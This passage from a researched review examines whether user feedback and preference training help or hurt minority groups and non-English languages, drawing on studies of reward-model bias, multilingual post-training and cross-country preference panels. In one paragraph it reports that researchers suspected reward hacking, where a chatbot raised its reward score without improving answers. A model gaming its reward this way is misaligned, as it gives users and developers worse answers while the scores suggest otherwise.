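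|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority ten to one, the reward model chose the answer the minority preferred less than half the time. A developer looking at the weighted accuracy would miss this, because it was almost the same as when the groups were equal.

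The effect also appeared in the finished chatbot. GPT-4 compared answers from the chatbot trained on the ten-to-one data with answers from the original model, judging them by each group's preferences. It rated the trained chatbot's answers better in 55% of the comparisons for the majority and 45% for the minority. Pooled feedback had probably made the chatbot worse for the minority than no feedback, although the test used only 50 prompts.

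Chakraborty and colleagues propose sorting users into clusters by their choices, training a separate reward model for each cluster, and repeatedly improving the chatbot for whichever cluster it serves worst. This raised the win rates to 57.5% and 60%, compared with 56% and 52% for a single reward model trained on equal numbers from both groups. The researchers also tested their clustering on groups of equal size, so it may work less well when one group is small.

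Majority rule can be an acceptable way to choose an answer, but it does the most damage when the minority has much more at stake. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose reading the information is worth 10 points to each of the 20% who need it and −1 point to everyone else. Including it would benefit users by an average of 1.2 points, but it would lose 80% of the comparisons, so a chatbot trained on them would leave it out.

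Family income is an example of hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues' term for anything that affects people's judgements but isn't shown to the reward model. They prove that when hidden context exists, a standard reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of being preferred to the other possible answers. The ranking therefore depends much more on how often people prefer an answer than on how strongly they prefer it.

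Better statistical methods can't fully fix this, because the data lack the necessary information. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that no method that outputs a single fixed set of scores can always recover the average benefit of each answer, even from unlimited comparisons. Pooling ranks the answers correctly when people's disagreements are random noise that is similar for every answer. That might be true of individual quirks, but it wouldn't be true of a consistent difference between regions.

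Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much users could lose on average. They define distortion as the average benefit that the best possible chatbot would provide, divided by the average benefit that the trained one provides. A distortion of 1 is perfect. They assume that people choose the answer that is better for them with a reliability β, in the same way that the reward model's formula turns a difference in scores into a probability. If each person makes one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion lower than

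(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

For β = 5, this is about 2.5. Someone who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 would then pick the first more than 99% of the time, yet users might still get only 39% of the benefit they could have had. The proof uses an example in which a small minority benefits greatly from one answer and everyone else benefits slightly from all the others. Gölz and colleagues choose the group sizes so that every comparison comes out at 50–50, so no one can tell from the comparisons which answer is the valuable one.

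The usual method of training a reward model and then optimising its scores can do much worse than this limit. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative, reaches the limit by looking for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat on average. These results are for worst cases that the researchers constructed, and ordinary users may lose much less. Distortion also concerns the average over all users, so even a chatbot with a distortion of 1 could serve a small group badly if that produced the highest average.

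### When a developer can tell groups apart

Much of this harm occurs only if a chatbot has to give everyone the same answer. If the 10% who prefer answer y write in Yoruba and the 90% who prefer x write in English, the chatbot can use the language of the prompt to learn which answer to give. Pooling preferences should therefore do less harm when groups write in different languages than when they share one.

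An English speaker in Delhi and another in Chicago might use the same words to ask what number to call in an emergency, but the correct answer is 112 in Delhi and 911 in Chicago. If most feedback comes from the United States, the reward model will favour 911. Yoruba speakers who switch to English because the chatbot handles it better also become indistinguishable from other English speakers in the data. A chatbot can sometimes avoid the conflict by asking where the person is or giving both numbers, provided that the majority doesn't rate the longer reply lower.

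*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method for developers who know which groups each person belongs to, perhaps from account settings. The method learns from one comparison per person and adapts its answers to the person's groups, even if the groups overlap. With enough data, every group gets the same guarantee that Gölz and colleagues proved for the whole population. If a group's members share a favourite answer that the method is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1.

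They tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using the ratings to simulate comparisons and to measure how well each group fared. The six groups included older or younger drinkers, coffee experts and people who worked from home. The method's average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08 (lower is better), compared with 1.28 for Nash learning on the pooled data. Serving the four coffees at random, which uses no feedback, gave 1.12, so the worst-served group would have been better off with no feedback than with pooled training. Pooled training raised satisfaction in the population overall but lowered it for several groups.

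Pooling did help in a second test. Brodkey and colleagues had a language model play people of different ages and educational backgrounds who rated six explanations of why the sky is blue, two of which were wrong. Choosing an explanation at random gave a worst-group distortion of 1.74. Pooled Nash learning lowered it to 1.36, and the new method lowered it to 1.07. Pooling probably helped because hardly anyone preferred the wrong explanations. User feedback may likewise help everyone when it exposes mistakes that all groups dislike, but help mainly the majority when groups want different things.

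Even when a group is visible, the developer needs enough data from it. In Brodkey and colleagues' analysis, the sampling error for a group depends on how many of its members give feedback. If a group makes up 1% of users and the developer samples users at random, it needs about 100 times as many comparisons to reach a given accuracy for that group as for the whole population. Recruiting members of the group directly requires far fewer comparisons. Without enough comparisons in Yoruba, a reward model may have to rely on what it learned from English speakers, and detecting that a prompt is in Yoruba will not help it much.

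Developers can also look for disagreement without knowing who disagrees. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores. Some people in the data had judged how helpful the answers were, and others how harmless. When a model learned from only one kind of judgement, differences between answers explained 77% or 89% of the variation in scores, depending on which kind. When a model learned from both, without labels showing which was which, the figure was 53%. A developer could treat such a drop as a warning that the pooled feedback combines different groups or standards, and then find out what they are.

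### When retraining should help everyone

Retraining should improve a system for every group if the system can correct one group's errors without adding to another's, and if every group keeps sending informative data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses systems that can fit their response to each input separately. For these systems, a change in the mix of users affects how often each input appears but not the best response to it. The conflict in Hashimoto and colleagues' simulation disappears, because it arose only when one straight line had to fit both groups.

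A large language model is much more flexible than a straight line, so Hardt's assumption may be closer to the truth for languages. But the result requires every kind of input to remain in the data, with enough examples of each to find the best response. A model might be flexible enough to respond well to both English and Yoruba but have too few Yoruba examples to learn from.

The feedback must also carry information that the system didn't create. People may rate an answer highly partly because it is good and partly because the chatbot has taught them what to expect. In Hardt's theory, the feedback on an item equals a stable part, *s*, plus β times the system's current score for it. (This β measures the system's influence on people, not the reliability of their choices.) Suppose *s* is 0.2 and β is 0.8. With repeated retraining, a score that starts at 0 rises to 0.2, then 0.36, then about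 0.49, and settles at *s*/(1 − β), which is 1. The starting score no longer affects the result, so the system has recovered from its initial mistake.

If speakers of another language were less easily influenced, with a β of 0.5, the same stable part would produce a final score of 0.4. A developer comparing the two languages could conclude that speakers of the first were much happier, when they were only more suggestible. Hardt also shows that if the system's influence is too strong for the scores to settle, penalising large scores during training can make them settle.

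Simulations of a recommendation service also suggest that feedback can correct an initial bias. In one simulation described in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), the platform started with inaccurate information about users' interests, and the bias disappeared as it learned their real interests from their behaviour. In another, retraining on people's reactions to recommended items reduced the bias from unrepresentative data. But users became polarised when the recommendations changed their opinions.

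Even under favourable conditions, a model that improves for everyone may improve more for some groups than for others. Suppose two groups don't interfere with each other, and a group's error rate halves whenever its data quadruples. People leave at the same rate as before, ν(R) = 1 − R, but 4,000 join the larger group each round and only 1,000 join the smaller one. The numbers in this table are invented but follow from these rules.

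| Measure | First round | Eventually |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the larger group | 4,000 | 160,000 |
| Users in the smaller group | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Error rate in the larger group | 15.8% | 2.5% |
| Error rate in the smaller group | 31.6% | 10.0% |
| Performance gap | 15.8 points | 7.5 points |
| Errors in the smaller group for each error in the larger | 2 | 4 |

Feedback greatly helps both groups here. As in the earlier example of a model update, the gap between them narrows in points while the ratio of their errors grows. The smaller group also shrinks from a fifth of the users to about 6%.

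For languages, this prediction is more plausible than the collapse that Hashimoto and colleagues simulated. The simulated service learns only from its current users, whereas a chatbot also learns from bulk text and paid examples, which remain available if Hausa speakers stop using it. Their theory better fits products that depend heavily on their users' data, as an autocomplete system might. New users may not arrive at a constant rate either. If dissatisfied people warn their friends, fewer new users will join and the smaller group will fall further behind.

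Cross-lingual transfer has the opposite effect. Suppose, in the example, that each piece of data from the larger group helps the smaller group a tenth as much as a piece of the smaller group's own data. The smaller group's error rate would then settle at about 5.4%, a little over twice the larger group's rate, instead of 10%. Transfer also weakens the conflict that makes an equal split unstable, because a group that loses some of its own data can still benefit from other groups' data. Researchers can measure the benefit between real languages by adding data in one language and testing the model in others.

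## Training experiments that add languages and dialects

Feedback changes a model mainly during post-training, so comparing models before and after that stage is a direct way to see how gaps between groups change. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) did this in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* with nine open models, all versions of Llama 2 or Mistral 7B. With about 7 billion parameters each, these models are small and old by 2026 standards, so the study better shows how post-training can change gaps than how large the gaps are now.

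### Three kinds of English

The researchers first used transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and another guesses a secret word. The players spoke US, Indian or Nigerian English. A model read each transcript up to just before the correct guess and tried to name the word.

Before post-training, the Llama model got about 5% of the words right and the Mistral model about 8%, with hardly any difference between dialects. Two teams had separately fine-tuned Mistral on example answers, which raised its accuracy by the following amounts.

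| Fine-tuned version of Mistral | US English | Nigerian English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +29.3 points | +20.3 points | +15.2 points |
| OpenChat 3.5 | +36.3 points | +27.9 points | +20.3 points |

Speakers of all three dialects got a much better model, but the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1 points. If Mistral started at 8% in every dialect, OpenChat also removed a larger share of the failures in US English than in Indian English, about 39% versus 22%.

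Preference training, which came after fine-tuning, changed accuracy much less. It significantly raised accuracy on US English in one model, Zephyr, and made no significant difference to any dialect in another, Starling. Most of the disparity therefore appeared during fine-tuning, when the models learned from example answers. These results provide little evidence about human ratings, because GPT-4 supplied the preferences for both models.

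The starting gap of 1 point may be small because the original models hadn't learned to follow instructions and could barely play the game. A model that gets 8% of the words right can hardly show a 17-point gap between dialects, so fine-tuning may have exposed a weakness in Indian English that was already there. The players also made up their own hints, and one group's transcripts may have been harder to guess from. US English doesn't always gain the most. When Ryan and colleagues repeated the test with Yi-6B, a Chinese model, post-training added 7.4 points in Indian English, 4.0 in US English and 2.4 in Nigerian English.

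### What ChatGPT's users did for other models

Ryan and colleagues also tested nine languages: Arabic, Bengali, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Russian, Swahili and Telugu. One test had multiple-choice questions about a passage, and in the other the model had to copy the answer from a passage. Scores on the multiple-choice test rose significantly in most languages and never fell significantly, even though the developers had mostly set out to build English chatbots. On the copying test, Starling and Tülu 2 (a version of Llama 2) improved in most languages, while Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine.

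The training data may explain this. Tülu's developers meant to use English examples, but language-detection software showed that 13.1% of their roughly 1.3 million examples were in other languages. Of these, 141,970 came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share, and about 28,000 came from the two other sources that the researchers traced. Starling's developers also used ShareGPT, while Zephyr was trained on UltraChat, which is 99.9% English.

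This is the closest thing to a natural experiment on the claim that wide release makes models better for everyone. People around the world used ChatGPT for their own purposes, and some of their conversations ended up in the training data of other models, though nobody planned to make those models multilingual. The models trained on these conversations improved in more languages than one that wasn't. Starling and Zephyr were both built from Mistral 7B, so the difference between them can't be due to the starting model.

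Tülu's training set contained 33,091 examples in Spanish, 23,293 in Korean and 71 in Bengali (about 0.005% of the total), although Bengali has far more speakers than Korean. After post-training, performance in Bengali on the copying test fell by 8.2% for Tülu, 9.7% for Zephyr, 12.7% for Llama 2 Chat and 0.8% for Starling.

Ryan and colleagues attribute the Bengali losses to the shortage of Bengali examples. That is plausible but can't be the full explanation, because Tülu improved on the multiple-choice test in all nine languages, including Bengali. Its largest gain was in English, so English's lead over the other languages grew in points.

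A more basic limitation is that the shared conversations contained only people's questions and ChatGPT's answers, with no ratings or complaints from users to show a developer what was wrong. A small model can get better at Korean by imitating a stronger model's Korean, but ChatGPT could not have improved in the same way by imitating itself. The experiment supports the idea that usage supplies useful multilingual data, but it doesn't test whether a developer can use feedback to find and fix its own model's failures.

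The data also wasn't assigned at random. The training sets for Tülu, Starling and Zephyr differed in many ways besides language, and the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't test individual changes because they were studying finished models. Training one model twice, once with the non-English conversations and once without, would better isolate the effect of those conversations.

### Recruiting speakers instead of waiting for users

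The Aya project asked people for data in their own languages. Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024) report in *Aya Dataset* that 2,997 people in 119 countries registered. They produced 204,114 examples in 65 languages, 31 of them low-resource. Each example pairs a prompt with a good answer that a volunteer wrote or improved.

Recruiting speakers produced a very different mix of languages from ShareGPT's. Malagasy had the most examples, with 14,597, and English made up about 2% of the total. Low-resource languages can be well represented in a dataset if a developer recruits their speakers.

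But the result depended heavily on who volunteered. Kurdish had only 79 examples, about as many as Bengali had in Tülu's data. In 12 languages, the five most active contributors supplied every example. One person wrote or edited everything in Zulu, and another did the same in Sindhi. One contributor, who submitted 3,684 entries in English, Somali and Arabic, misunderstood the task and entered text extracts and their continuations instead of questions and answers. In a language with few volunteers, such a mistake can affect much of the data. The volunteers were also mostly young and male, so even a language with many examples may represent a narrow group of its speakers.

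A developer's earlier decisions can waste people's work, as happened with Wolof. It wasn't among the 101 languages the organisers had prioritised, but volunteers contributed so much that Singh and colleagues added it to the dataset. *Aya Model* (2024), which describes the model trained on this data, reports using 199,500 examples in the other 64 languages and excluding Wolof because the model wasn't being built for it. The Wolof contributions therefore got through the third of the five links but not the fourth.

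Cohere, the company behind Aya, released a successor in 2026 that covers 70 languages, including Wolof. *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which has 3.35 billion parameters and is small enough to run on a phone. The team gave low-resource languages extra weight at every stage, including in the bulk text and the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. They compared the model with others of similar size on school maths problems in 35 languages.

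| Model | Average accuracy, 35 languages | Standard deviation between languages | Average accuracy, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya Global | 52.8% | 11.7 | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.4% | 26.5 | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.9% | 33.6 | 6.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 62.5% | 26.7 | 20.9% |

Tiny Aya had a lower average score than these other models, but in the African languages it scored nearly twice as high as the best of them. That makes it the better choice for a school in Kano, although it still got about six in ten of the African-language problems wrong.

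These results show that a developer can deliberately narrow gaps at a given model size. They aren't evidence that user feedback helps, because Tiny Aya's post-training relied heavily on synthetic data. The team translated prompts by machine, had three larger models answer many of them, and used one of those models to combine the best parts of the answers. Cohere also ran the comparison itself, on benchmarks it had chosen and partly extended.

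### Whether preferences carry over between languages

A shortage of Turkish feedback matters less if what a model learns from English speakers' preferences also improves its answers in Turkish. Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* by fixing the amount of preference data and varying the number of languages. They started with Aya 23, a model with 8 billion parameters that covers 23 languages and had no previous preference training.

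The researchers took about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT and translated them into the other 22 languages. For each prompt, one model answered in the target language, while a weaker one answered in English and software translated its answer. A reward model picked the better answer. The researchers trained Aya 23 both with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model, and with direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the model learns directly from the recorded choices.

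GPT-4 Turbo then compared each trained model's answers with those of the original model on 200 prompts per language. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the trained model won minus the percentage it lost.

| Preference data | Reinforcement learning, all 23 languages | Reinforcement learning, English | DPO, all 23 languages | DPO, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 examples in English | 7.5 | 9.0 | 2.7 | 18.5 |
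| 10,000 in each of 5 languages | 18.6 | 25.0 | 4.7 | 22.0 |
| About 2,200 in each of 23 languages | 16.0 | 16.0 | 9.9 | 8.0 |
| 10,000 in each of 23 languages | 16.4 | 18.0 | 11.2 | 26.5 |

English data alone helped other languages a little. Under reinforcement learning, spreading the same number of examples over English, German, Portuguese, Turkish and Vietnamese helped much more. It also helped the 18 languages with no preference data, where the trained model's margin was 19.4 points, slightly better than the average for all 23. Adding data in those 18 languages did not improve results further on this test, but it did on a summarising test. Under DPO, by contrast, covering all 23 languages roughly doubled the average margin.

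With only 200 prompts, chance could move any figure in the English columns by about 13 points in either direction, so these figures don't establish that multilingual data is better for English speakers than English data.

Raising the number of examples per language from about 2,200 to 10,000 improved results with DPO but not with reinforcement learning, and the model deteriorated badly if reinforcement learning went on too long. The researchers suspect reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward score without improving what the score was meant to measure. A reward model that scores text in some languages inaccurately gives the chatbot more ways to do this.

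Three features of the experiment make transfer look easier than it might be for a neglected language. Aya 23 had already learned all 23 languages from bulk text and example answers, so the 18 "unseen" languages were new only at the preference stage. The prompts were translated from ones written by ShareGPT users, who Dang and colleagues note came disproportionately from the Global North. No person rated any of the answers. The model learned to write answers that a judge preferred, but its scores on multilingual exams barely changed, and its accuracy in maths fell slightly under both methods.

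A more recent experiment, *CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026), used only English preferences. Two models wrote 64 answers to each of 20,000 prompts in each of seven European languages, and a reward model trained on the English preferences scored the answers. The researchers then used DPO to train each model towards its highest-scoring answers and away from much weaker ones.

The stronger of two AI judges rated both trained models above their originals in all seven training languages, and also in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh, which weren't in the training data. The second judge, which was less reliable on a multilingual test, found smaller gains and rated the original version of one model higher in Danish and English. The larger model, EuroLLM-9B, scored 0.2 to 0.5 points higher on exams in Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish after training, though these languages weren't in the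 training data either. These gains are tiny, and all three languages have close relatives among the training languages.

Zhang and colleagues also found that adding data in a language can make a model worse at it. When they fine-tuned EuroLLM-9B on ready-made example answers in all seven languages, its exam scores fell in every language, by 3.8 to 9.9 points. The answers were machine translations in every language except English, so poor translation can't explain the drop in English. The researchers attribute the losses to the model overwriting abilities it already had, which was less of a problem when it learned from its own answers.

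### Reward models outside English

Both experiments depend on a reward model that can tell good answers from bad ones in many languages. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) translated an English test of this ability into 23 languages. Each item has a prompt and two answers, and the model should choose the answer people preferred in English. Guessing would score 50%.

On average, general chatbots acting as judges lost 3 points compared with English, while reward models that output only a score and models trained with DPO each lost more than 8. GPT-4 Turbo picked the better answer from 81.9% of the time in Persian to 85.2% in French. A reward model based on Qwen 2 7B did so 75.5% of the time in Portuguese and 60.5% in Greek.

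Unreliable scoring like this could stop feedback from narrowing a gap even if a developer weighted every language equally. Training would include Greek speakers' conversations, but the scores for those conversations would contain more mistakes.

Reward models have since improved. The English-trained one that Zhang and colleagues used scored 88.2% on average across the 23 languages, higher than GPT-4 Turbo's earlier score. This is good evidence that reward models don't need preference data in every language to judge answers to ordinary questions. But none of the 23 languages comes from sub-Saharan Africa. *mR3* (2025) also describes reward models as still weaker outside English and attributes this to a lack of reasoning examples in low-resource languages.

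M-RewardBench also counts the same answer as better in every language. Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish checked a sample and, after corrections, agreed with the English choices at least 94% of the time. That supports this approach for most of these questions, but the researchers also found examples where the preferred answer changed with the language. The benchmark doesn't test for such cases, so a reward model could get a perfect score by applying English speakers' preferences to everyone.

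Ryan and colleagues give an example of how narrow those preferences can be. They took 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had Starling's reward model score answers naming each of 181 countries. It ranked the United States second, after Morocco. Its ranking of the countries in a 2023 Gallup poll correlated at 0.85 with American adults' opinions of them.

The Starling chatbot was trained on this reward model's scores but didn't adopt its ranking. The chatbot's preferences stayed close to those of the original Mistral model. Ryan and colleagues conclude that a reward model has little effect on subjects that don't come up in training. This limits both the harm a biased reward model can do and the benefit feedback can bring. A developer could collect high-quality ratings from Nigerian users and see no change in how the model handles Nigerian topics, unless the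 training prompts include those topics.

### What a given number of examples buys

The same number of examples may help more in a low-resource language than in a high-resource one. Another 1,000 examples would have made Tülu's Bengali data 15 times larger and its English data less than 0.1% larger. If each doubling of the data brings a similar improvement, developers would gain more per example by collecting Bengali data than English data.

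The experiments support only part of this argument. When Dang and colleagues replaced 40,000 of their 50,000 English examples with examples in four other languages, the average across all 23 languages rose and performance in English did not visibly drop. This suggests that English examples had reached diminishing returns. But the researchers didn't compare the value of 2,200 examples in English with 2,200 in Hindi.

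Zhang and colleagues allow a better comparison between languages, because they used the same number of prompts in each and reported the results separately. With the stronger judge, Tiny Aya gained least in English, where the trained version won 55.5% of comparisons, and most in Dutch, where it won 66.3%. EuroLLM-9B didn't follow this pattern, winning 54.9% in English, more than in Danish or Italian but less than in the other languages. All seven languages have much more text than Hausa or Quechua, so these results can't show how much an example helps in a truly low-resource language.

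An added example in a language like Wolof may be worth less than the arithmetic for Bengali suggests. A model that has seen little Wolof in its bulk training text has to learn the language and the task together. Machine translation could supply examples cheaply, but it is least reliable in such languages. Human examples cost more and may all come from one person, as in Aya's Zulu data. I think returns diminish in English, so I would still favour collecting human examples in these languages, but nobody has shown how many are needed.

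### Whether transfer makes local data unnecessary

Relying on transfer between languages is best justified for general habits, such as following instructions and giving complete answers. Models improved in 18 languages that were absent from their preference data, and a reward model trained on English preferences improved answers in Welsh. A developer with a limited budget could reasonably collect preferences in a few varied languages and expect many others to benefit.

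Tiny Aya provides some of the best evidence on the other side. Cohere made several regional versions from one model trained on bulk text in 70 languages. The versions whose regional training left out African languages did significantly worse in those languages, even though the team had merged each of them with a version trained on every region. Salamanca and colleagues also cite earlier research that found that training in one language mainly helps related languages and has little benefit for distant families. That could explain why small gains are easier to achieve in Swedish than in Amharic.

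Models also seem to need examples in a language to respond safely in it. On a set of harmful prompts in ten languages, Qwen3-4B responded safely 85.8% of the time on average but only 1.6% in its worst language. In Swahili, 91% of its responses were invalid and another 7% were unsafe. Tiny Aya responded safely to 94% of the Swahili prompts. Its developers found that their models were safest in languages that had fine-tuning examples.

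But Cohere generated much of its data with larger models, so the Swahili result supports training in the local language without showing that local people must supply the data. Peppin and colleagues, also at Cohere, still argue that data from fluent speakers is critical and recommend long-term funding for people to produce it. Their argument is more convincing for local knowledge and dialect than for general skills, because a larger model can't supply reliable data about customs that were missing from its own training data.

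A model can contain local knowledge but fail to use it when asked in the local language. Salamanca and colleagues asked Tiny Aya about everyday life in 16 countries and regions, such as which foods are common in Algerian school cafeterias. The model tended to answer more accurately in English than in the local language, especially for questions about Africa and South Asia. A Hausa speaker could therefore get a worse answer about Nigeria than an English speaker asking the same question.

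Simulating local users is one possible substitute for recruiting them. *CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 mini to play people from ten countries in East and Southeast Asia who wanted help with, for example, a wedding or a funeral. GPT-5 mini also played the assistant, with access to hidden notes about local taboos, and graded the conversations. The researchers fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on the 27,860 dialogues that received perfect marks. The table gives the models' scores for assistance on a scale from 1 to 5.

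| Model and language of conversation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, English | 3.03 | 3.10 |
| Llama 3.1, local languages | 2.46 | 2.55 |
| SEA-LION v4, English | 2.83 | 2.88 |
| SEA-LION v4, local languages | 2.76 | 2.79 |

Training on nearly 28,000 dialogues raised the scores by less than 0.1 points and left Llama's gap between English and local languages almost unchanged. Llama's helpfulness score in English rose by 0.36 points, but its honesty score fell by 0.11. Tan and colleagues call the gains modest and regard them as proof only that the approach is feasible.

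The simulated users may have caused the problem, since they were limited to the information about each place in GPT-5 mini and its reference material. GPT-5 mini gave slightly worse help to some minorities, such as Tamil Hindus in Southeast Asia, and a model trained on its answers could inherit that weakness. But the fine-tuning method may also have caused the problem. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have to repeat the training with the same number of conversations from real people in those countries.

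Transferring preferences from English cannot supply local preferences that differ from those of English speakers. Ryan and colleagues found that post-training moved models' answers to opinion surveys closer to American views, relative to the views of people in China, Jordan and Nigeria. A reward model that transfers English preferences perfectly would have the same effect in every language, so its value depends partly on how much people in different countries disagree about what makes a good answer.

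## Surveys and preference panels across countries

User feedback can point out mistakes, such as a wrong emergency number for Delhi, or express tastes. People can reasonably disagree, for example, about whether a message of condolence should mention God. If tastes differ between countries, a developer has to find out which answers people want in each place. Researchers have studied this by paying people in many countries to judge chatbot answers. Varied feedback has a better chance of helping in these panels than in ordinary use, because the researchers choose whom to ask.

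### Rankings that change with the raters

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 English-speaking people born in 75 countries. They matched the British and American samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, and set quotas elsewhere so that each region had similar numbers. In late 2023, they asked each participant to hold six conversations: two on any topic, two on something that reflected their values, and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

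Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by how often each one beat the others. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower in the United States. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because the order of the top ten models varied a great deal when the researchers repeatedly drew 100 participants at random. Rankings also depended on the subject, with Zephyr doing better in conversations about controversies than in open-ended ones. Regions could therefore rank models differently because people there asked about different things.

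Subject matter can't explain all the disagreement, however. The researchers found that preferences still differed among people who asked nearly the same question, such as the seven religious and seven non-religious participants who asked whether God exists. In the American sample, the most popular model was a person's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others, though this was well above the 25% expected if all four had been equally good.

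Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one model for the whole American sample. Groups of 10 tended to choose worse models than groups of 100. When 100 white people chose, average satisfaction was slightly higher than when a representative group did, but non-white participants were worse off. The simulations used real people's ratings, and this result matches the majority effect that the mathematical models predict.

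Before the conversations, participants rated how much various qualities in a chatbot mattered to them. They largely agreed about factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a chatbot should reflect their values, which had an average rating of 54. Feedback about errors should therefore be easier to pool across countries than feedback about values.

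### People can only choose among the answers shown

Suppose some users who write about struggling with a loss want a reply that draws on their faith, while others want a secular reply about how healing takes time. If the developer only asks people to compare secular replies, the data will show which of these replies religious users prefer, but not that they wanted a religious one. Recruiting more religious users won't change that.

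*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a study at Meta of whether the problem occurs in practice. To measure what people want, the researchers first had the polling company YouGov survey a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for a wedding toast or help talking to one's mother, and for each request chose among four answers in a language of their country. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers selected the other three so that two expressed opposing values and one was balanced.

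Most of the requests tested one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from an international survey of values. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise autonomy, tolerance and having a say in decisions. The researchers scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged each person's scores on each dimension. In all five countries, people's averages clustered around the middle but varied widely.

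21 models from several developers answered the same requests in English, and GPT-4o scored their answers. Nearly all the models scored on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people matched or exceeded the lowest model score on both dimensions.

This doesn't mean that the models satisfy only 41% of people, because the main analysis leaves out every case in which someone chose Llama's default answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time. With those choices included, people's scores shift towards self-expression, though many people in every country remain on the survival side. The exclusion also leaves little data per person: of the 20 requests an American saw, about 14 concerned the two dimensions, and only five or six remain after removing 61% of the choices. Averages of about three choices per dimension would vary widely by chance even if everyone had the same tastes.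 The models' scores average over all the relevant requests, which makes the models look more alike than the people.

The researchers' evidence about the range of answers is stronger because it doesn't depend on how they scored people. Developers usually collect candidate answers by running a model several times with some randomness in its word choice. When Zhang and colleagues collected four answers per request this way, an average of 15% of the sets of four contained an answer with traditional values and 30% contained one with survival values. The randomness changed the wording more than the values. For example, when a user admitted to procrastinating and wanted to chat, all four of GPT-4o's answers began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind or what they were putting off.

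To get more varied answers, the researchers asked one model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with an answer reflecting traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with one reflecting survival values rose from 30% to 53%. One of GPT-4o's replies to the procrastinator now suggested trying five minutes of work, and another defended slowing down. The instruction didn't name specific values, so the models could already write such answers but rarely did so by default.

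To test the effect on training, the researchers took 5,463 opening messages from PRISM and paired them with three sets of candidate answers. GPT-4o acted as a rater with a fixed preference, for example always choosing the more traditional answer. They trained Llama models on its choices, and GPT-4o then compared the trained models with the originals on 608 other messages. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B beat the original after direct preference optimization. A score of 50% means training made no difference.

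| Value the rater wanted | Ordinary answers from one model | Ordinary answers from 21 models | Deliberately varied answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |

Training Llama on ordinary answers from one model hardly moved it towards traditional values. When answers tied as the most traditional, the researchers picked a winner arbitrarily, so many of the recorded choices carried no information about tradition. Using answers from 21 models helped a little, but much less than asking a single model to vary its answers. Other methods mostly gave similar results, but showing the 8-billion-parameter model ten examples without training it failed to move it towards survival values with any of the three sets of answers.

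Because GPT-4o made the choices, the experiment is better evidence for the problem than for the remedy. A rater who applies one preference to every question should be easier to learn from than a person with mixed feelings, yet training on ordinary answers still mostly failed. But the experiment doesn't show that religious people would prefer the retrained models. The judge's decisions also matched the researchers' own labels only 86% of the time on the first dimension and 78% on the second. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the remedy is weaker and expect later work to provide the best test.

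The published Community Alignment dataset contains 233,319 comparisons of AI answers by 3,603 paid participants in five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first round of each conversation, participants chose among three deliberately varied answers and one default answer. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much opinions differ on the same question.

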